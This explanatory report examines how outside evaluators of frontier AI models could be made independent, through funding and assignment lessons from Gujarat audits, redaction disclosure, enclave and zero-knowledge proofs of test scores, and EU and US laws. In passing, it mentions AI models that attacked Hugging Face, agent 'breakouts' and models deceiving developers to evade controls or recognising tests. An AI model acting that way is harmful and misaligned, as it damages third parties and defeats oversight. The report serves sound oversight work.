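Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old rules, where the auditors did not know that anyone might check. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where an auditor faking a pass would probably put them.

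| | Auditors' reports | Engineers' checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particle limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once also reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the scheme.

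About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules, with most of the drop at the dirtiest ones. Duflo and colleagues think the owners expected the regulator to get more reliable reports and act on them. That expectation was realistic, since the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment.

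The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, though non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the spot checks. Without spot checks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. An auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of measuring would still be tempted to make up the numbers.

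### Which parts could work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the first instalment coming from the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. An evaluator's income would then depend less on the company she was assessing. But if the industry body also decided who got the money, a harsh evaluator might worry about offending all the companies. The Gujarat results also don't show that central payment works on its own.

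Random assignment is harder in AI because there are so few evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, all doing much the same job. Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the AI field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. They have different specialities, so a lottery might send SecureBio's biologists to inspect network controls. Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave even fewer evaluators. The safety consultant Robin Bloomfield pointed out that people with the right expertise have probably had contact with the companies during their careers.

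Even a lottery among a few evaluators could help, though. If one of three qualified evaluators is lenient, a company free to choose may pick it every time, while a lottery would pick it a third of the time.

Repeat checks are in one way easier for AI than for factories, because a company can save a checkpoint and let someone else test exactly the same model, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day. But mismatches are harder to interpret for AI. Honest engineers using the same equipment should get similar smoke readings, but if two honest evaluators give a model the same tasks, one might find that it solves 30% and the other 45% because one wrote better instructions. The company would also have to open its systems to a second set of outsiders.

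Paying evaluators for accuracy could be harmful if it meant paying them to agree with each other, since two evaluators who missed the same danger would both earn the bonus. It would be safer to reward evaluators for finding dangerous capabilities in test models known to have them.

AI evaluators also have far fewer potential clients than auditors in Gujarat had. An auditor who upset one factory could approach hundreds of others, but an evaluator cut off by OpenAI or Anthropic loses access to a large share of frontier models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

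### When borrowers pay for their own credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The large agencies once charged the investors who read the ratings, but since the 1970s they have mostly charged the borrower, which wants a high rating.

Standard & Poor's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1974, a few years after its rival Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's did the same, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The rise occurred only where the conflict of interest was larger, for instance on bonds likely to bring in higher fees.

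This is fairly good evidence that payment changed the ratings. The new ratings weren't necessarily worse, since Standard & Poor's may have been too harsh before, but greater accuracy would not obviously explain why the rise followed the fees.

Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that support the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared a rating agency that issuers pay with one that investors pay, and found a larger gap between their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and other debts. They found that the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them.

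Issuers could also shop around by asking several agencies for a preliminary opinion and paying only the one they chose. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to require payment upfront. An AI company could pay its evaluator before the tests begin and commit to publishing the report whatever the result.

### Who pays AI evaluators

METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face incident, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It can afford to refuse payment because donors fund it. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

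METR isn't fully independent, even though it refuses money. It has disclosed that AI companies give it free use of their products and access to unreleased models, and that both give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at these companies. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

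An unpaid evaluator may also give the company a say in what she publishes. Under an unpaid agreement, METR assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic named in September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator, has a much larger conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. They were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group to help companies adopt its Claude models, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on them.

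If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, its consultants would find Claude harder to sell. This gives Accenture a reason to be lenient even if Anthropic never pressures it. The evaluators work for Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which may provide some distance. However, NPR found that neither company's press release on the evaluation work addressed the conflict. Anthropic accepts that its funding arrangement isn't ideal, but said that the work was too urgent to wait and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

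A possible takeover can also create a conflict of interest. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that a client might buy could lose a sale as well as its next contract if it displeases the client.

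### The evaluators' minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets "minimum operating conditions" for evaluations. Evaluators who adopt it answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio's disclosure about its four days with Astra came from this process. Such disclosures let readers see when an evaluator had little time, though AEF-1 can't give evaluators more of it.

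The Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for making them credible, as Charnock and colleagues note. A public letter that evaluators issued on 18 September 2026, since signed by more than 200 researchers, includes specific conditions on money. As AFP quotes it, organisations that embed evaluators should not

- be owned or governed by frontier AI companies,
- have "other significant commercial business with them", or
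- accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings.

Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, unless a joint business group doesn't count as significant. METR appears to meet all three conditions. The letter doesn't rule out a flat fee from the company under assessment, so Anthropic's direct payments could be acceptable by themselves. But even with a flat fee, the evaluator has an incentive to avoid unwelcome findings if both sides know it could lose the next job over them. Gujarat's auditors faced the same incentive, and the threat of losing their certification did little to counter it.

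The signatories also want evaluators to control their own findings and have protection from retaliation. Anthropic's own criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company under evaluation.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over publication during private talks. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, the companies still wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

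These sources are anonymous, but Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but they are more of a problem here because, if the company also decides what is confidential, it can use the clause to block the evaluator from publishing its findings.

Anthropic replied that Reuters's description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. These replies support much of the story, since Anthropic confirmed that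 it can block some reports and OpenAI confirmed that it can remove parts of them.

On 15 October Anthropic described its terms in more detail. NDTV reports that evaluators in the lowest of its three access tiers, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the two higher tiers don't, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. For METR, which is in the highest tier, the redactions must be narrowly defined, and Anthropic can't veto METR's findings.

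It makes sense to start new evaluators on stricter terms, because Anthropic doesn't yet know how well they keep secrets. But a small nonprofit that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to write an agreeable first report.

The companies have also discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and leave fewer available to everyone else.

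Evaluators can also soften a report even when no clause requires it. After OpenAI commented on the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood Research edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information. They also acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This was candid, and the concern is legitimate, because a harsh report on one incident could prevent an independent investigation of the next. But readers can't tell how much stronger the report would otherwise have been.

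### What a redaction tells the reader

Readers can learn something from a redaction only if they know about it. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 20 of 100 assessments, and the company removes the finding from 10 of those 20 reports. It also removes genuine trade secrets from 20 of the other 80. Then 90 published reports mention no serious problem, and 10 of those 90 omit one that the evaluators found.

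| What the reader knows about a report that mentions no serious problem | Number of reports | Chance that it hides one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, because nobody discloses redactions | 90 | 11% |
| The company redacted nothing | 60 | 0% |
| The company redacted something | 30 | 33% |
| The company redacted something that the evaluator calls material | 15 | 67% |

(The last row assumes that the evaluator also considers 5 of the 20 trade-secret redactions material, perhaps because they removed evidence that a reader would need to judge a conclusion.)

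Disclosure lets readers trust the 60 clean reports that nobody altered and question the rest. Without it, they have to be slightly suspicious of every clean report. Disclosure also discourages companies from redacting too much, because readers will suspect they are hiding something worse than a trade secret.

This works only if evaluators routinely disclose redactions. OpenAI says that evaluators "can" disclose major redactions, which leaves unclear what counts as major. If an evaluator mentions none, readers can't tell whether there were none or the evaluator chose not to disclose them. Reports would be clearer if they always stated how many redactions the company had required, even if there were none. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information and that evaluators say whether any redaction is material to their conclusions.

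Apollo's terms with OpenAI are close to this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. If a redaction removes the evidence but leaves the conclusion, readers have to rely on Apollo's judgement, so who chose and pays the evaluator matters more as the company redacts more.

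Apollo faces a stricter rule for publishing what employees tell it: it needs either OpenAI's formal attestation or independent proof. If two engineers mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this without OpenAI's attestation only if it found proof such as a gap in the monitor's log.

A reader can't tell from a single refusal to attest whether the statement is false. OpenAI should refuse if the engineers were wrong, but its lawyers might also advise against confirming something true, particularly while California is suing the company. If Apollo asks about 100 statements, of which 80 are true, and OpenAI confirms 60 of the true ones and none of the false ones, then half of the 40 refusals concern true statements.

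She could learn more from the pattern of OpenAI's confirmations and refusals. If OpenAI confirmed nearly every statement that reflected well on it and refused nearly every one that didn't, its refusals would look less like caution and more like concealment. For her to see this pattern, Apollo would need to publish how many attestations it requested on each subject and how many OpenAI refused.

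## Cryptographic and hardware proof without full disclosure

When a company redacts the evidence from a report, readers have to trust the evaluator's account of it. If the evidence is an automated test score, cryptography and special hardware can make much of that trust unnecessary.

Suppose a safety condition lets a company release a model only if it gives harmful answers to at most 20 of 2,000 prompts. The evaluator keeps her prompts secret because the company could train the model to pass them. The company won't share the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, because anyone who copied them would have the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem. In September, a regulator who can see neither the prompts nor the weights hears that the model passed with 12 harmful answers. In December, customers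 are using a model with the same name, and he wants to know whether it is the one that passed.

A model's name doesn't prove which model a service is running. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit of services offering Meta's Llama models, which found that a third of the services deviated from the official weights. The auditors could detect this because Meta publishes those weights. With a closed model, an outsider can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). This might reveal a change, but it can't show that the earlier answers came from the tested model.

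### Committing to a model and a test

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single weight in a model file produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A company can therefore commit itself to a file by publishing its hash, without revealing the file.

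In the example, the company publishes a hash of its weights before the test, and the evaluator publishes a hash of her prompts and scoring rule. She adds a long random number to her file before hashing it, so that nobody can confirm a guess about the prompts by hashing the guess. The published hashes prevent her from changing the test after seeing the score and prevent the company from later passing off a different file as the tested model. She can also use a hash to register a test plan in advance while keeping it secret.

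In December, someone with access to the company's servers hashes the weights there and compares the result with the September hash. A match proves that the two files are identical. It doesn't prove that the evaluator's test ran on that file, that the score was 12, or that the company is using that file to serve customers. The regulator still has to trust someone with on-site access on those three points.

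A hash of a model's weights can also be too strict or too narrow a check. Companies often compress a model before serving it by storing each weight less precisely, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost the same. Switching off a filter or rewriting the model's hidden instructions can change its behaviour a lot without changing the hash. The commitment should therefore cover the whole configuration that customers use.

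### Running the test in sealed hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't normally read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two parties who don't trust each other can use one:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
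2. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs the list of hashes. This signed list is the attestation.
3. The company and the evaluator each check that the hashes match software they trust, and approve the code for the test.
4. Each sends its secret files to the enclave in encrypted form.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed output and shuts down.

The company and the evaluator now need to trust each other much less, but they have to trust the chip manufacturer and the software. They also have to assume that the manufacturer and the cloud provider aren't working together against them.

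*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to cover the regulator's question. In September the enclave signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the test code and the prompts to the score, and publishes it in a public log. In December the company serves its model from enclaves too. Each one hashes the weights it receives and stops if they don't match September's statement. Every answer comes with a signature linking it to the tested model and its score. The regulator can check this signature by posing as a customer. A copy of the model running outside these enclaves has no such check, so customers would have to reject unsigned answers.

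Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one of these systems could expose the weights and the prompts.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts for each of three tests. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. At that speed, a test that generated a million tokens would take more than six days. Most of the slowdown came from running the model on a general-purpose processor, which produced only 2.04 tokens per second even without the enclave.

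Newer GPUs have largely removed the slowdown caused by confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after tuning, a protected model ran almost as fast as an unprotected one.

The prototype also had to compress the model, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. An enclave can do the compression and certify which model the compressed version came from. But the compressed version could still pass a dangerous-capability test that the full model would fail.

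### Two pilots with AI companies

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this kind of test, ran a pilot in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for the real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing and approving the code.

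In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that used real confidential material. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had processed before, covering subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers. The technical report gives no scores, running time or cost.

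The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. The company's code runs inside the enclave, so an evaluator needs to know that the code won't send her prompts out. The method lets a company hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Gemini relied on too many proprietary components for this to be practical, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that its hash matched the published source code. Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud, also used its own services to sign and verify the enclave's attestation.

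Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose these gaps and plan to revisit them. Even so, the pilot protected the prompts better than sending them to Google over an ordinary connection and relying only on a contract to stop the company from keeping them.

### Proving a score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) lists three requirements: an honest prover can convince the checker, a dishonest one almost never can, and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. In a pre-deployment evaluation, the statement would be that the model matching a given cryptographic commitment achieved a given total score for its answers to a given set of prompts.

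These proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Running a language model mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the company says that multiplying table A by table B gives table C, and each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can choose a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only three million multiplications. If C contains an error, the two results will almost certainly differ. If the calculation uses whole numbers and keeps only remainders after division by a prime of about two billion, the chance of missing the error is at most one in two billion.

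In this example the checker can see all three tables. A zero-knowledge system applies related random checks to tables that the company has committed to but not shown, and masks whatever the checks would otherwise reveal. The checker needs to trust only the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, not the company, an auditor or a chip manufacturer.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how to prove that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated score, but their test data was public. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the evaluator but not the prompts from the company, which needs both to build the proof. The evaluator could hand over the prompts after the company had committed to its weights, when it would be too late to train that model on them. But the company could train its next model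 on them, so the evaluator would need new prompts for each model.

To answer the regulator's question, the company would prove in December that its answers came from the model it committed to in September. He could collect 300 answers as an ordinary customer and only then ask for the proofs. If all 300 proofs were valid, he could be 95% confident that the company was using another model for fewer than 1% of requests, provided it couldn't tell which requests were his.

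### The cost of a proof

Proofs have become practical for much larger models:

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

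The zkLLM timing comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The other two come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which compares Solberg's own system, Sable, with Anthropic's FlashProve. The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so the times are only roughly comparable.

A proof in Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but costs only 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If each of the evaluator's 2,000 prompts and its answer totaled 4,096 tokens, proving the whole test would cost about $128 and occupy one GPU for 51 hours. That is cheap compared with delaying a release. However, each proof leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs, the number produced by ten tests of this size, would expose a secret model's weights.

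A harder problem is that the proof may not describe the model customers use. Companies run models with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests handled at once. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so Sable proves the behaviour of a whole-number version of the model. On one set of texts, this version's top choice for the next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For the proof to cover the model customers use, the company would have to serve them the whole-number version.

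In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by committing to the model as the company runs it and checking random parts of the calculation, with an allowance for rounding. At the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work. It is too early to rely on this method, because the paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and its main full demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

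### Use in release decisions

As of December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have used an attested or mathematically proved test result in a release decision. Google's pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite after Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) had appeared in March, so it wasn't a condition for launching a new model. The company's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), describes a pilot and doesn't mention release decisions. Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on Meta's model, and its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the company's enclave research as a way to protect weights and users' data.

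The largest models don't yet fit this kind of setup. Google's pilot used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs, and Trask and colleagues list clusters of that kind as future work. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing time. Negotiating and reviewing would have been a serious problem for SecureBio, which had four days with GPT-6 Astra. Companies and evaluators would need to agree on the software and contracts well before a model was ready.

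### What a valid proof can leave out

A proof that a model gave 12 harmful answers to 2,000 prompts doesn't establish whether the prompts were too easy or the model recognised the test. Secrecy can also make a bad test harder to notice, because without seeing the prompts, the company can't object that the evaluator scored harmless answers as harmful. A second evaluator, bound to the same secrecy, could review the prompts and scores.

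A company can also choose which results to prove. Trask and colleagues cite a study of a public leaderboard. The study found that one frontier developer had privately tested 27 versions of a model and published the best score. Attestation would have confirmed that the score was genuine but would not have revealed the other 26 versions.

A company might publish a cryptographic commitment to the model it sells and never mention a more capable one that only its researchers use. The regulator could verify that every answer from the public service came from the committed model and still learn nothing about the second model.

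Conditions about people's conduct are the hardest to prove this way. Under OpenAI's rule about pausing after a serious alarm, for example, an enclave could prove that the approved monitoring program was running and had raised an alarm, but it couldn't prove in advance that the engineer on duty would stop a training run that her managers wanted to finish.

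## Laws and legal agreements that make conditions binding

The prospect of a fine or a lawsuit might make an engineer stop a training run, which an enclave can't do. A legislature can write safety rules that a company must follow before anything goes wrong, or it can let the company choose its own precautions and make the company pay for any harm.

### Rules beforehand or damages afterwards

The economist Steven Shavell compared these two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A town can inspect a restaurant's kitchen every year, or it can leave customers who fall ill to sue. The threat of lawsuits works well if the owner knows more than an inspector about keeping his kitchen safe, can afford to pay for the harm he causes, and expects customers to sue him. If he has little money, or if customers rarely work out which meal made them ill, the town needs inspectors.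 (Shavell also counted administrative costs, which favour lawsuits, because courts cost money only when somebody sues.)

Frontier AI companies know more about their models than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer liability over detailed rules. A company has the checkpoints, the training data and the results of failed tests, while a regulator who writes a detailed rule may require a safeguard that is obsolete a year later. But the company's advantage is smaller than it looks. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and a government may know more than any company about who is trying to build a biological weapon.

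The test of ability to pay favours regulation. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It saves society $5 billion on average, which is more than it costs. But if a court could collect only $200 billion from the company, the safeguard would save the company just $1 billion on average, and a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it. A court might collect that little even from a company worth far more before the accident, because its shares would probably collapse afterwards.

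If the company also expects to escape a lawsuit half the time, the safeguard is worth only $500 million to it. The chance of a lawsuit depends on the harm. The attack on Hugging Face had an obvious victim, and California sued within four months. Other cases are harder to trace. Reuters reported that AI companies have often disclosed their agents' other breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, investigators may never find the person, let alone their conversation with the model.

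Liability may therefore be enough for ordinary harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, while the harms that safety frameworks cover need rules set in advance. Shavell thought society should often use both. A regulator can set a minimum standard, and a court can punish a company that met the standard but ignored a known danger.

### Four kinds of legal requirement

A company that plans to release a model on Friday must wait if the law requires approval and an authority has not yet given it. If the law requires only publication, the company must post its safety assessment by Friday but can release the model whatever the assessment found. A yearly audit may check the following spring whether the company kept its promises. Punishment comes later still, after a court has decided that the company broke the law.

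Only an approval requirement guarantees that an outsider who can block a model's release has considered the model before customers get it. The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois do not require approval for frontier models. Their laws rely on publication, audits and penalties, although the EU can also intervene directly.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk. These companies must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

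A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies in some other way. A company that signs must define in advance how much risk it will accept. It must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The office doesn't have to approve the report, so the company can send it and release the model on the same day.

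The Code goes further than the American state laws on outside testing. Appendix 3.5, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires companies to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if it searched early and couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, companies may well use the second exception quite often.

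The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can require a company to reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

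The Commission can use this power to stop a deployment, but it will probably do so after release, once it has had time to read the report. The duties also apply only if the company puts the model on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only in its own research in California may fall outside them.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they use outside evaluators and how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively in their own work.

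The developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new model. The report must state, among other things, how far third parties took part in assessing the model, but a developer can report that none did and still comply. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a breach of the developer's own framework.

SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so that part of the definition wouldn't cover it. Another part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

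SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The list doesn't include outside evaluators. An OpenAI engineer who learns that a monitor has been switched off therefore has clearer protection if she writes to the attorney general than if she tells METR's on-site assessor. She has good reason to care about this difference, because OpenAI has dismissed three researchers in a dispute over contact with outsiders.

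New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the act requires safety disclosures and incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

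The version of the act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to a condition on release, because it prohibited a company from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act closer to California's.

Charnock and colleagues quote two requirements of Illinois's SB 315. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. It must also hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with that part of the law. Broadband Breakfast reports that Illinois was the first state to require such audits, which begin in 2028.

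Months after a company releases a model, an annual auditor might find that it skipped a promised test. This is too late for that model, but the company will know that the auditor is coming back the next year. The auditor also checks only whether the company complied with its framework, and the framework's safeguards may be too weak.

California has begun to regulate the auditors too. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions Californian laws signed in the autumn of 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. Two bills introduced in 2025 had proposed different ways to do this. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about them. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers,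 and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court. This legal benefit would have encouraged developers to seek outside checks, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in the negotiations over Illinois's law, according to Broadband Breakfast, and helped shape New York's. Their involvement probably made the laws easier to pass and more practical to follow. It may also help explain why neither law requires a company to ask permission before deploying a model.

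### The federal FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would go further than the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would sort developers into three tiers, and each higher tier would also have the duties of those below it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Developer | Who is covered | Main duty |
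| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework, with a yearly independent audit of compliance |
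| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed body to assess continuously whether the risk is acceptable |

The yearly audit in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles the one in Illinois. The bill allows the developer to pay its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer still chooses the auditor, which was one of the main problems with pollution audits in Gujarat.

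Unlike any of the state laws, the top tier requires the licensed body, called an independent verification organisation, to judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the company follows them. It can see unredacted records at any time. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations, which would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry.

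Under the bill, protection is good enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could be a very low standard. If a company expected a model to produce $500 billion in benefits and the model had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be only $10 billion, and the model would pass. A verifier might be able to reject the $500 billion estimate as too optimistic, but she would have to cut it by 98% for the model to fail.

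The Under Secretary must also revoke a verification organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable protection, unless the organisation had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the organisation a strong reason not to overlook problems, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, because an unnecessary warning does it little harm and a missing one could put it out of business. A developer that receives a long list of warnings may find it hard to tell which few matter.

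If the organisation concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

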